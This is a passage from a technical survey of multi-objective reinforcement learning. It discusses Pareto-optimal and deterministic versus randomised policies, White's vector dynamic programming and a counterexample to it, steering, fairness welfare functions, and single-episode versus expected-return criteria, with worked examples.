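| 6 | 34,243 | 238 | 36 |

In the version without random moves, a grid with six columns has only six Pareto-optimal returns, and rounding loses little. A common measure of quality is the area of the region that the returns dominate, down to a fixed reference point. This area is 252.6 for the exact set and 253.0 for the set rounded to 0.1. The rounded figure is higher, so some rounded vectors slightly exceed what any policy can achieve. On a second test, a five-by-five grid in which the agent can move in circles, the method finished within twelve hours only when it rounded to whole numbers.

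Mandow and colleagues do without mixtures, which would avoid the explosion, because randomising may be unacceptable in some settings, for instance on ethical grounds.

### White's dynamic programme and a gap in its proof

Their method is a version of an algorithm from White's 1982 paper, which extends ordinary dynamic programming to vectors. Instead of one value per state, it stores a set of vectors. Every set starts with the zero vector alone. In each round, for every state s and action a, the algorithm picks one stored vector v(s′) for each possible next state s′ and computes

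r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) · v(s′).

It does this for every combination of picks and every action, then deletes the dominated vectors.

In the three-action example at γ = 0.9, the algorithm stores (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1) in the first round. The second round produces nine vectors, one for each sequence of two actions. The algorithm deletes (1.9, 1.9), which comes from taking a₃ twice, because taking a₁ and then a₂ gives (3, 2.7). It keeps the other eight.

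After n rounds the algorithm has considered only the first n steps. Mandow and colleagues warn that this can mislead, because one policy may dominate another over an infinite horizon without dominating it over any finite one. In the three-action example at γ = 1/3, the schedule that takes a₁ once and then a₂ forever returns (3, 1.5), which dominates the (1.5, 1.5) of "always a₃". After n steps, however, the second component is 1.5(1 − 1/3ⁿ⁻¹) for the schedule and 1.5(1 − 1/3ⁿ) for "always a₃", so the schedule is always slightly behind in that component. The algorithm therefore never deletes a₃ at this discount factor.

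A more serious problem arises when transitions are random. White claimed that each round produces exactly the Pareto-optimal returns of policies that depend on the state and the time step. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) shows that this is false for processes with a fixed end. The counterexample has two states, two actions, three decisions and a final reward. A search through all 64 policies finds six Pareto-optimal returns from the first state, but White's equations give thirteen.

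One of the extra vectors is (30.0, −7.8). Working backwards through the equations shows that, to achieve it, an agent in the first state at the third decision must take the first action if it was also in the first state at the second decision, and the second action if it was in the second state. A policy that depends only on the current state and the time can't do this.

The proof fails at this point because White assumed that if the agent can attain each of the chosen vectors v(s′) separately, some single policy attains their weighted average. But the policies that attain two of these vectors may prescribe different actions for the same state at a later step. With one objective this conflict never arises, because a single policy can be best from every next state at once.

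Mifrani repairs the theorem by allowing policies that remember all the states the agent has passed through. The agent can then follow a different plan after each next state, and White's equations give exactly the Pareto-optimal returns. A search through all 16,384 such policies in the counterexample finds the same thirteen vectors. The original claim also holds for policies without this memory if all transitions are deterministic, as in the three-action example, or if there are at most two decisions. Transitions are random in the submarine experiments of Mandow and colleagues, so their counts are for policies that can remember the route so far.

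White's equations therefore don't help a designer who wants policies that depend only on the state and the time. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, offer a different method for processes with a fixed number of steps. Their variables are the probabilities of each state-action pair at each step, which satisfy linear constraints like those for occupancy measures. The deterministic policies correspond to the corners of the region that the constraints define, and the algorithm moves between Pareto-optimal corners until it has listed all of the Pareto-optimal ones.

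The list leaves out some policies that a user who refuses randomness might want, because Mifrani and Noll count a policy as Pareto optimal only if no policy, random or deterministic, dominates it. In Mifrani's counterexample, one of the six policies returns (27.6, 0.4). The algorithm would omit it, because an even draw between two of the others, which return (26.5, 5.5) and (28.7, −2.0), has an expected return of (27.6, 1.75). The algorithm would omit DI in Space Traders for the same reason.

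Some users want a deterministic policy that doesn't change over time. White's algorithm may not give them one, because it chooses the current action without checking what the stored plan does on a later visit to the same state. Wiering and de Jong's (2007) method for deterministic environments stores the plan behind each vector and keeps only plans that take the same action whenever they return to a state. In the three-action example, this leaves (30,0), (0,30) and (10,10). A user who applies the minimum then gets 10 instead of 14.21, but the agent needs no memory.

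## Switching according to the reward received so far

A schedule fixes every switch between base policies before the episode begins. An agent can instead switch when its accrued reward for one objective falls behind. In the three-action example, it can take a₂ when the first component of its accrued reward is larger than the second, and a₁ otherwise. At γ = 0.9, this agent takes a₁, a₂, a₂, a₁, a₂, a₁, a₁ and a₂, which brings its accrued reward to (8.55, 8.53).

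When γ is at least 1/2, the gap between the two components of the return is never larger than the latest discounted reward. Each discounted reward is at least half the size of the one before and goes to the objective that is behind, so it leaves a gap no larger than itself. The discounted rewards shrink to zero, so the gap does too, and at γ = 0.9 the return is exactly (15,15).

This example has no randomness, so the rule produces the same actions every time, as a fixed schedule would. Switching based on accrued reward is more useful than switching based on time when an agent can reach the same state at the same time with different histories.

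### Two histories, one choice

Roijers and colleagues give an example where utility is the smaller of the two reward components. An agent arrives in a state with an accrued reward of either (5,0) or (3,3), and then chooses between a reward of (4,4) and a reward of (0,5). After (5,0), the second choice is better because it makes the total (5,5) instead of (9,4). After (3,3), the first choice is better because it makes the total (7,7) instead of (3,8).

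Roijers and colleagues conclude that a policy that uses the reward history can beat one that does not. They use the ESR criterion, which scores each episode separately. If the two histories are equally likely, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Total after (5,0) | Total after (3,3) | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take (4,4) | (9,4) | (7,7) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always take (0,5) | (5,5) | (3,8) | 4 | 4 |
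| Balance the totals | (5,5) | (7,7) | 6 | 6 |
| Do the opposite | (9,4) | (3,8) | 3.5 | 6 |
| Toss a fair coin | either | either | 4.75 | 6 |

Under ESR, the balancing rule is strictly best. Under SER, it ties with the coin, and even with the rule that makes the worse choice after each history. All three take (4,4) half the time, so each has an average return of (6,6). SER depends only on how often the agent takes each action, not on the history before it.

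If (5,0) occurs with probability p instead, the highest possible SER score is 7 − 2p. The balancing rule always reaches it, and so does a stochastic policy that picks (4,4) with probability 1 − p. The opposite rule reaches it only at p = 1/2. Using accrued reward can therefore help a deterministic policy under SER by replacing randomisation. It never beats a well-chosen stochastic policy, because the conversion through occupancy measures gives every policy with memory a stationary stochastic counterpart with the same expected return.

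### Why accrued reward is enough for ESR

Under ESR, adding the accrued reward to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single objective. Suppose episodes last T steps, and let W_t(s,g) be the highest expected utility available to an agent that is in state s at step t with accrued reward g. Then

W_T(s,g) = u(g), and W_t(s,g) = maxₐ E[W_{t+1}(s′, g + γᵗr)].

This is a Bellman equation in which the only reward is the utility at the end. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal, whatever the shape of u, as long as it can depend on the state, the step and the accrued reward.

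Planning is difficult because the number of accrued rewards to consider can double at every step, as the number of different returns did for discounted schedules.

SER has no equation of this kind. The utility applies to the average return over all episodes, including those that never reach state s, so the best action in s depends on the returns in other episodes.

### Steering

When the user cares about the average reward over a long run, the agent can use its record of past rewards to correct that average. Roijers and colleagues cite one such method, steering, which Mannor and Shimkin proposed in 2001.

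1. The designer chooses a target set of acceptable average reward vectors, and a reference state to which the agent keeps returning.
2. At each return, the agent computes its running average x, which is the total reward so far divided by the number of steps.
3. If x is in the target set, the agent may continue with its current base policy.
4. If not, the agent finds the point c in the target set that is closest to x. It uses c − x as weights on the objectives and follows the base policy that is best for those weights until the next return.

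Suppose the user in the three-action example wants an average reward of at least 1.4 per step in both objectives. There is only one state, so the agent returns to it after every step and can switch actions each time. It starts with a₁, so its average is (3,0) and the nearest acceptable point is (3,1.4). All the weight goes to the second objective, so the agent takes a₂, and the average becomes (1.5,1.5). It takes a₂ again, and the average becomes (1,2). The first objective is now below 1.4, so the agent switches back to a₁. After n steps, neither average is more than 1.4/n below the required 1.4.

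The general guarantee needs a convex target set that contains at least one attainable average, y. Let dₙ be the distance between the running average and the target set after n steps, and let B be the largest possible distance between a reward and the point c. After the next reward r,

(n + 1)²dₙ₊₁² ≤ n²dₙ² + 2n(x − c)·(r − c) + B².

Because c is the nearest point of a convex set that contains y, y scores at least as high as c under the weights c − x. The best base policy for those weights scores at least as high as y on average, so the expected value of the middle term is zero or less. The expected value of n²dₙ² therefore grows by at most B² per step, and the root-mean-square distance from the target set after n steps is at most B/√n. The argument goes back to David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on games with vector payoffs.

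With several states, the argument uses round trips from the reference state instead of single steps. It also requires that, under every base policy, these trips not be too long on average or vary too much in length. If the agent cannot return to the reference state, it cannot keep switching policies to steer its reward. In Main and Randour's example, the agent moves permanently from the second objective to the first, so it gets only one decision.

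If no attainable average lies in the target set, the running average approaches the attainable point closest to the set. With floors of 1.6 in the three-action example, that point is (1.5,1.5). Like the Frank–Wolfe method, steering repeatedly picks the best policy for the direction in which the current average falls short. But steering averages the rewards the agent has received, rather than the expected returns of the policies computed so far, so it also corrects for bad luck.

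In Space Traders, the two-leg delivery problem, that correction limits the number of failures. Each trip starts from planet A, so the agent can switch policies between trips. Suppose it takes the safe route both ways (II) whenever its success rate so far is below 0.88, and otherwise teleports out and returns by the safe route (TI). Because II never fails, a failure can occur only when the rate before the trip is at least 0.88, so 100 trips can include at most 12 failures. An agent that instead chooses II with probability 0.2 and TI with probability 0.8 on each trip averages 12 failures per 100 trips, but has more than 12 in about 42 per cent of such runs.

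Steering is slower here, taking roughly 12 units of time per trip over 100 trips, compared with 11.2 for the lottery. The agent loses time by making extra safe trips after bad luck, and it has no faster base policy to switch to after good luck. Over a very long run the difference disappears, because the share of safe trips settles at one fifth.

The guarantee applies to the running average, so it does not extend to a discounted return. With discounting, the first few rewards get much of the weight, and the agent cannot make up for them later.

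### Steering without a known reference state

*Reinforcement learning of pareto-optimal multiobjective policies using steering* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2015) presents two algorithms that combine stationary deterministic base policies. The first, w-steering, adapts the earlier approach directly and needs to know in advance which states are recurrent, meaning that the agent is sure to revisit them. The second, Q-steering, does not need this knowledge, which a designer may not have. In the experiments, both performed well when the agent knew the recurrent states, and Q-steering did substantially better when it did not.

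In *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017), both algorithms also improved substantially on stationary deterministic policies. The possible gain depends on the environment and is zero when a single base policy already reaches the best attainable point.

Vamplew and colleagues also let a person adjust the target during learning while looking at a plot of the Pareto front. They also applied Q-steering to a home with solar panels, where the agent controls a battery and approximates the value function instead of storing it in a table.

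### Fairness between objectives

In some problems each objective stands for the interests of a different person or group, and the utility function expresses how fairly the policy treats them. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Siddique, Li and Cao, uses the generalised Gini welfare function for this purpose. It sorts the components of a vector from smallest to largest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the smallest component:

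φ(x) = ω₁x₍₁₎ + ω₂x₍₂₎ + … + ω_N x₍N₎, with ω₁ > ω₂ > … > ω_N > 0.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the vector (15,5) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7, and (10,10) scores 10. The function has three properties that Siddique, Li and Cao associate with fairness. Increasing any component raises the score, a transfer from a larger component to a smaller one raises it if the transfer is less than the gap between them, and swapping components leaves it unchanged.

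The function is concave because it equals the smallest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the objectives. Siddique, Li and Cao apply it to the expected return, so their criterion is SER. They make three theoretical claims.

Their first claim is that a convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest welfare. This is true if the set includes mixtures, but not if it contains only the deterministic policies needed for linear weightings. In the three-action example, the deterministic set contains "always a₁" and "always a₂", which both score 6 with the weights above. "Always a₃" scores 10 and an even draw scores 15. The proof finds a best policy for each assignment of the weights, then treats these as one policy. Here, though, "always a₁" is best for one assignment and "always a₂" for the other.

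The second claim is that some nonstationary policy achieves higher welfare than any stationary one. The formula in the proposition shows only that its welfare is at least as high, which is trivially true because a policy with memory can ignore its memory. Siddique, Li and Cao count random policies as stationary, so under SER with one discount factor, no nonstationary policy can achieve higher welfare than the best stationary one.

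Switching can do strictly better than stationary *deterministic* policies, but not in every problem. In the three-action example with γ = 0.9, the best stationary deterministic policy scores 10, alternating between a₁ and a₂ scores 14.5, and the balancing rule scores 15. With the extra action that gives (2,2), there is no gain, because always taking that action is already the best policy.

The example that Siddique, Li and Cao use to illustrate this claim doesn't require memory either. An agent with an accrued reward of (10,0) chooses between (0,10) and (5,5). Judged on future rewards alone, (0,10) scores 2 and (5,5) scores 5, but the totals are (10,10) and (15,5), which score 10 and 7. Because the agent always arrives with the same accrued reward, a stationary policy that takes (0,10) in that state also scores 10. The agent only has to account for the earlier reward when planning. Their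 proof has the same weakness, as it assumes that a stationary policy maximises the welfare of later rewards alone.

Their third claim, that random policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, is also stated as a weak inequality. How often the inequality is strict depends on which deterministic policies are allowed. At γ = 0.9, the balancing rule is deterministic and scores 15, the same as the coin. At γ = 0.3, the coin scores 2.14, while the best deterministic policy scores 1.63, even if it can use time and accrued reward.

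Siddique, Li and Cao propose three learning algorithms. Each trains a single neural network that takes the user's weights as an input, so the user can choose weights after training.

- F-MDQ modifies an existing method called Envelope, replacing its weighted sum with the Gini function when it compares actions.
- FN-MDQ also gives the network the discounted reward received so far in the episode.
- FNS-MDQ adds random action selection to FN-MDQ.

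They tested the algorithms in three simulated domains, with five runs per method. In the first, the agent manages populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat. In the second, it collects gold, gems and stones on a five-by-five grid. In the third, it chooses which of seven products an online shop should advertise. The table gives each method's hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of returns the method's set of policies dominates, followed by the reported spread.

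| Domain (objectives) | F-MDQ | FN-MDQ | FNS-MDQ | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species (2), in 10⁴ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 2.82 ± 0.03 |
| Resources (3), in 10⁵ | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 17.51 ± 3.73 |
| Advertising (7), in 10⁹ | 10.45 ± 2.40 | 10.51 ± 2.42 | 10.62 ± 2.45 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |

Adding accrued reward raised hypervolume by about 5 per cent in the species domain, 20 per cent in the resources domain and under 1 per cent in advertising. Adding both accrued reward and random action selection raised it by 31, 44 and 2 per cent respectively over F-MDQ. The differences in advertising were far smaller than the spread between runs. In the species domain, only FNS-MDQ beat the best existing method, and by less than the spread between its runs.

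Hypervolume measures the range and quality of the policies a method finds, not their fairness. Siddique, Li and Cao report that their methods had the highest welfare in all three domains. They also report that FNS-MDQ beat FN-MDQ in the species domain, and FN-MDQ beat F-MDQ. In the resources domain, FNS-MDQ had the highest welfare even though its results were less equal across objectives, because it collected more in total.

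These results provide little evidence about whether the best policy with memory beats the best one without. F-MDQ compares actions by the welfare of the reward from the current step onwards, so it can miss good stationary policies, and FN-MDQ may just be correcting that error.

### Learning a deterministic policy under SER

Accrued reward helps an agent under ESR but can mislead it under SER. An agent that took a risk and got lucky has a high accrued reward, but the average over episodes also includes the times when the risk failed. Ding and colleagues therefore start from a learner that tracks the reward it should have expected from its actions so far, rather than the reward it received.

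They tested how often such a learner finds the best deterministic policy in Space Traders, DI, which takes the direct route out and the indirect route home. Even using the expected reward does not let it find DI reliably, because at planet B that reward is zero on the success objective whichever route the ship took. The learner still usually settles on ID, the slower policy with the two routes reversed.

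Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. The first changes the rewards so that a failed leg subtracts 1 from the success objective, which lowers the equivalent floor from 0.88 to 0.76. A ship that took the direct route out then arrives at B with an expected accrued reward of −0.1. Going home directly adds 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the floor, so the learner correctly rejects the direct route home. In a variant of the problem, the ship passes through an extra state before a failure on the direct route can happen. The accrued reward at B then does not include the penalty, and the remedy fails.

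The second remedy is an algorithm called MOSS. For each state, it estimates the probability p of reaching that state and the average return in episodes that don't reach it. It then scores each action by its effect on the average return over all episodes. MOSS works in the original problem, but its estimate of p is too low because it includes episodes in which the learner was exploring. In a variant that swaps the time penalties of the two legs, ID becomes the best policy, with a success rate of 0.9. If the estimate of p is below 0.978, that rate appears to fall below the floor, and MOSS chooses DI instead.

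In the third remedy, the agent chooses one of the nine deterministic policies at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. It then only has to learn each policy's average return, and makes no decisions at planet B.

Each experiment consisted of 20 runs of 20,000 episodes. The table shows Ding and colleagues' counts of the runs that ended with the best deterministic policy. The learning rate, which controls how far each new episode moves the estimates, was either constant or gradually reduced to zero.

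| Method | Version of Space Traders | Constant rate | Decaying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accrued reward | Original | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for failure | Original route map | 10 | 20 |
| Penalty for failure | Extra state | 0 | 0 |
| MOSS | Original | 15 | 20 |
| MOSS | Swapped time costs | 0 | 0 |
| Commitment to a whole policy | Original | 14 | 20 |

With a decaying learning rate, the first method found ID instead of the best policy in all 20 runs, so more stable learning made it fail more consistently. Commitment was the only approach that worked in every variant. In the published version of the study, it missed the best policy in only one run across all variants.

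The failures of the commitment method at a constant rate come from noise in the estimates. With a single objective, a small estimation error can only make the agent choose a slightly worse action, but with a floor it can make an unacceptable policy look acceptable. In one run, the policy that takes the direct route both ways succeeded several times in a row, and its estimated success rate rose above 0.88. The learner temporarily rated it the best, although its true rate is 0.81.

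Commitment is impractical in larger problems because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. K-learning, a 2024 algorithm by Vincent that Ding and colleagues also discuss, finds the best policy in most runs by conditioning on the agent's whole route, but the memory it needs also grows exponentially with the number of states. Ding and colleagues suggest looking instead at policy-gradient methods, which adjust all of a policy's parameters together rather than choosing each action from local estimates. These methods usually learn random policies, but Röpke and others (2024) found that their policies typically became deterministic during training.

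## What a single episode looks like under each kind of policy

At γ = 0.9, the mixture policy, the coin toss at every step, alternation between a₁ and a₂, and the greedy schedule all have expected returns at or near (15,15) in the three-action example. But a user who runs only one episode gets very different results depending on the policy.

| Policy | Expected return | Return of one episode | Standard deviation per objective | Average return on the worse objective |
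|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, one fair draw per episode | (15,15) | (30,0) or (0,30) | 15 | 0 |
| Fair coin at every step | (15,15) | Usually between 8 and 22 on each objective | 3.4 | 12.2 |
| Alternation | (15.79, 14.21) | (15.79, 14.21) every time | 0 | 14.21 |
| Greedy schedule | (15,15) | (15,15) every time | 0 | 15 |

Under the mixture, one of the objectives gets a return of zero in each episode. Its average of 15 comes entirely from the episodes in which the draw selected the other policy.

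If the policy tosses a coin at every step, step t adds either 3γᵗ or nothing to the first objective, which has a variance of 2.25γ²ᵗ. The tosses are independent, so the variances add up to 2.25/(1 − 0.81) = 11.84, and the standard deviation of the first objective's return is 3.44. The two returns always sum to 30, so the worse one falls below 15 by as much as the better one exceeds it, about 2.8 on average. In about 15 per cent of episodes, the worse objective gets less than 10, the return it would get under "always a₃".

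Under the mixture, one toss decides the whole return, while the other policy spreads the return over many tosses, the largest of which decides only 3 points out of 30. A single toss can also decide very little. If a policy takes a₁ for six steps, randomises at the seventh and then takes a₂ forever, the toss decides only 1.6 points, and the return is either (15.65, 14.35) or (14.06, 15.94).

If the policy tosses a coin at every step, the standard deviation as a share of the expected return is √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)). This is 73 per cent at γ = 0.3, 23 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 7 per cent at γ = 0.99, because a higher discount factor spreads the weight over more tosses. For the mixture policy, it is 100 per cent at any discount factor.

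### Luck in the environment and luck in the draw

All the variation in the three-action example comes from the agent's own tosses. When the environment is random too, the variance of a mixture's return splits into two parts. If X is one component of the return and the mixture draws base policy πᵢ with probability pᵢ, then

Var(X) = Σ pᵢ·Var(X | πᵢ) + Σ pᵢ·(E[X | πᵢ] − E[X])².

The first sum is the variance within each base policy, which comes from the environment. The second is the variance between the base policies' averages, which comes from the draw.

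The table breaks down the variance in Space Traders for the 80/20 mixture of TI (teleport out, safe route home) and II (safe route both ways), and for DI, the best deterministic policy for the user's floor.

| Policy and objective | Variance from the environment | Variance from the draw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 mixture, success | 0.102 | 0.004 | 0.106 |
| 80/20 mixture, time | 10.2 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
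| DI, success | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| DI, time | 20.25 | 0 | 20.25 |

The random draw between II and TI accounts for about three quarters of the mixture's variance in time, since a trip takes 22 units under II and at most 10 under TI. The draw has almost no effect on the variance in success, which comes from the teleporter.

Choosing a deterministic policy removes only the variance that comes from randomly drawing a policy. DI still fails on 10% of flights, compared with 12% for the mixture. Its successful trips always take 16 units, while the mixture's take 10 or 22. II is the only one of the nine policies with no variance, because it uses only routes that never fail.

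The split also depends on what counts as the environment. If the captain chooses between II and TI by the weather, the policy is deterministic and the variance from the draw is zero. The ship's trips still have exactly the same probabilities as under the mixture, so replacing the coin with the weather doesn't help a user who dislikes the gap between 10 and 22 units.

### Why a mixture never wins when each episode counts separately

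Under ESR, the score of a mixture is

E[u(G)] = Σ pᵢ·E[u(G) | πᵢ] ≤ maxᵢ E[u(G) | πᵢ].

As with two base policies, this holds for any utility function, because each episode follows exactly one base policy, which makes the score linear in the draw probabilities.

Under SER, the utility u applies to the mixture's expected return, Σ pᵢ·E[G | πᵢ]. The whole gain from mixing comes from averaging the returns before applying u.

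The result extends to every randomised policy, because an agent could make all its random draws before the episode starts, as in the first step of Main and Randour's proof. A policy that flips a coin at every step is then a mixture of deterministic schedules, one for each sequence of heads and tails. Under ESR, at least one of those schedules does as well as the coin-flipping policy.

| Policy | Minimum, SER | Minimum, ESR | ln(1 + x₁) + ln(1 + x₂), SER | ln(1 + x₁) + ln(1 + x₂), ESR |
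|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₃ | 10 | 10 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Mixture | 15 | 0 | 5.55 | 3.43 |
| Coin at every step | 15 | 12.2 | 5.55 | 5.50 |
| Alternation | 14.2 | 14.2 | 5.54 | 5.54 |
| Greedy schedule | 15 | 15 | 5.55 | 5.55 |

The coin beats "always a₃" under ESR, even though "always a₃" is the best stationary deterministic policy. This is consistent with the result because the coin's base policies are schedules, including the greedy schedule. An agent that can count steps doesn't need to randomise under ESR, though randomising can help an agent that can't.

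The mixture is optimal under SER with either utility, but it has the lowest ESR score in the table with both. How much it loses depends on the utility, because the logarithms hardly penalise a return of (18,12), while the minimum falls by the full 3 points.

### When the user judges several episodes together

Many users fall between the two criteria. A shipping company might look at the average of 100 trips, which is neither one trip nor infinitely many. Its score for a policy is

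E[u((G₁ + … + G_N)/N)],

where G₁ to G_N are the returns of N independent episodes. With N = 1 this is ESR, and as N grows it approaches SER if u is continuous and the returns are bounded. With the minimum as utility, the policies score as follows.

| Policy | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₃ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixture | 0 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Coin at every step | 12.2 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
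| Alternation | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Greedy schedule | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The mixture first beats "always a₃" when the user judges six episodes together, but it takes about 230 episodes to beat alternation. The policy that flips a coin at every step beats alternation from 13 episodes onward.

With two or more episodes, a mixture can beat all its base policies, because the score is no longer linear in the draw probability. If the agent draws "always a₁" with probability p in each of two episodes, the two draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the average return is (15,15). The score is 30p(1 − p), which reaches 7.5 at p = 1/2, while both base policies score 0.

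How quickly the mixture approaches its SER score depends on the shape of the utility function. When the utility is the minimum, any deviation from (15,15) lowers the score by the full size of the deviation, so the mixture's shortfall is about 12/√N. The sum of logarithms is smooth and has its maximum at (15,15), so a small deviation lowers the score only in proportion to its square, and the shortfall is about 0.9/N. At N = 100, the shortfall is 1.2 for the minimum and 0.009 for the sum of logarithms.

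### Objectives judged over finitely many trials

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues study the same mismatch for a wider class of problems in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In convex reinforcement learning, the objective is a function of how often the agent visits each state, such as how closely its visits match an expert's. SER with a concave utility is one of these problems because the expected return is linear in the occupancy measure.

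Researchers usually apply the objective to the expected visit frequencies, which assumes infinitely many episodes, or "trials". Mutti and colleagues point out that a robot trained in a simulator may get only one trial in the real world. They therefore apply the objective to the visits the agent actually makes over N episodes, then take the expectation, as in the N-episode score above.

They also bound the loss from optimising for infinitely many episodes when the user will judge only N. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

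4LT·√(2S·ln(4T/δ)/N),

where T is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, and L limits how fast the objective changes with the visit frequencies. The bound shrinks like 1/√N, but its constants are large. The objective can't vary by more than 2L in total, and with ten states, ten steps and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 2L only after about 53,000 episodes. The evidence that the loss matters in practice therefore comes from examples.

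Mutti and colleagues give three examples, each small enough to solve exactly and each judged on a single episode. They ran each policy 1,000 times.

- In the exploration problem, the agent has six steps to spread its visits evenly over three states. The best policy for a single episode is deterministic, uses memory and always achieves an even spread. The best policy for infinitely many episodes randomises in all three states, so some episodes are uneven.
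- In the investment problem, the agent has five steps to choose between a safe state with a low reward and a risky one with a high reward, and the objective concerns the worst 40 per cent of outcomes. The best single-episode policy reacts to how the risky investment has gone so far, and does significantly better than the policy optimised for infinitely many episodes, which can't react.
- In the imitation problem, the expert spends a third of its time in one state and two thirds in the other. Over twelve steps, the best single-episode policy matches this exactly every time, with four visits to one state and eight to the other. Twelve independent random draws would produce that split in only 24 per cent of episodes.

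### Why one episode calls for memory

*Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) proves that for a single episode, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses the whole history. The argument is the same as for accrued reward under ESR, except that the whole history is added to the state.

Under ESR, policies that use only the state and the step can do worse than policies with memory. In the previous section's example, where the agent arrives with an accrued reward of either (5,0) or (3,3), the best policy with memory scores 6, compared with 5.5 for the best policy without it.

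A policy without memory doesn't need to randomise if it can use the step count. An episode can reach a given state at a given step only once, so the expected score is linear in the action probabilities there, and some single action does at least as well as any random choice. In the same example, the best policy without memory always takes (4,4), while choosing by a fair coin scores 4.75. Mutti and colleagues also argue that the best policy without memory must randomise wherever the best action depends on the history, which is too strong for policies that can use the step count. Randomising can help only when one rule has to cover several visits to the same state, as the coin does in the three-action example.

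When the user judges several episodes together, whether the agent needs memory depends on how it runs them. If it runs them one after another, they amount to one long episode, and an agent that remembers earlier episodes can correct for their results. The same applies to several copies of an agent that run at the same time and can communicate.

Copies that cannot communicate may have to randomise. Suppose two copies each choose once between a₁ and a₂, and the user's utility is the smaller component of their average reward vector. If they follow the same deterministic policy, they choose the same action and score 0. If each tosses a coin, they choose different actions half the time, which gives (1.5, 1.5), so they score 0.75 on average. If they could coordinate, they would score 1.5 every time.

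Planning with memory takes a lot of computation. With two states and two actions, there are about a trillion possible histories of 20 steps, and Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best single-episode policy is NP-hard. Learning is less of an obstacle. If a planner could solve each problem, the agent's total shortfall over K episodes of learning would grow only like √K, so its average shortfall per episode would shrink.

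### Episodes that never end

In *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) show that the difference between finitely and infinitely many trials does not always disappear when the horizon is infinite. Mutti and colleagues (2022) had suggested that it does.

With discounting, the early steps keep a fixed share of the weight, so later steps can't average out early luck. In one example from the literature, the agent moves at the first step to one of two states and stays there forever. The cost is the sum of the squared shares of discounted time spent in each state. If the agent chooses by a fair coin at γ = 0.9, the expected shares are 0.1 for the starting state and 0.45 for each of the other two, for a cost of 0.415. But in every episode the shares are 0.1 for the starting state, 0.9 for the chosen state and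 0 for the other, for a cost of 0.82.

Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound on this gap for costs that curve upwards everywhere, by at least an amount c. Over N episodes, the average cost exceeds the cost of the expected frequencies by at least

(c/2N) · Σ Var(d(s,a)),

where d(s,a) is the share of discounted time that one episode spends on action a in state s. If the cost in the three-action example is the sum of the squared shares of a₁ and a₂, then c = 2 and the bound is exact. The coin at every step costs 0.5 + 0.026/N. The theorem covers only stationary policies, but the same calculation gives 0.5 + 0.5/N for the mixture. Its excess cost is 19 times as large, which is the ratio of the two policies' variances.

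Their upper bound concerns the cost of one particular batch of N episodes, each cut off after H steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, it differs from the cost of the expected frequencies by at most

L·(√(2SA·ln(2H/δ)/N) + 2γᴴ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For the three-action example with H = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.71L at N = 100, while the largest possible difference is 2L. Making the episodes longer shrinks only the term 2γᴴ, so a user with few episodes cannot make up for it by running each one for longer.

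The result changes if the objective uses long-run averages instead of discounted sums. If every stationary deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, and the objective is bounded and continuous, the gap vanishes for stationary policies. In the three-action example, flipping the coin at every step then gives an episode an average reward of (1.5, 1.5) per step with probability 1. The mixture is not a stationary policy, so this doesn't apply to it. It still gives (3, 0) or (0, 3), however long the episode lasts.

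If an episode can become stuck in one of several sets of states, the gap can remain even for stationary policies. Santos and colleagues simulated three small problems, with 100 runs each. As γ approached 1, the gap disappeared in two of them but not in the third, where the agent gets stuck in one of two states. When they added a little noise so that the agent could move from any state to any other, the gap disappeared in all three as γ approached 1. At lower discount factors, the gap remained with or without noise.

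### Planning for a single episode

Santos, Sardinha and Melo followed their work on evaluating policies with a paper on finding them, *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025). They prove that in some discounted problems, the best policy that uses the time step is strictly better than every stationary policy, and the best policy with full memory is strictly better still.

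The method adds to the state a running discounted count of visits to each state-action pair. If the utility depends only on the vector return, the accrued reward is enough, which takes one number per objective. The agent plans for H steps, and ignoring later steps adds at most 8LγᴴM to the shortfall, where M = 1 when costs are unscaled.

If the designer rescales the costs to lie between 0 and 1, M is 1 divided by their original range. Without rescaling, the bound is about 0.0002L at γ = 0.9 and H = 100.

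The planning problem is NP-hard even when the cost is smooth and convex. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. The agent goes through the list and decides whether to include each number, and the cost is the squared difference between its total and the target. A policy with zero cost exists only if some subset adds up to the target.

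Santos and colleagues therefore don't compute a complete policy. Before each action, the agent simulates 4,000 continuations from its current state and record, using Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more simulations of the actions that look promising. It takes the best action found and plans again. They compared this planner with a random policy and with the best policy for infinitely many episodes, with ten runs per setting. The table shows the average cost of a single episode, so lower is better.

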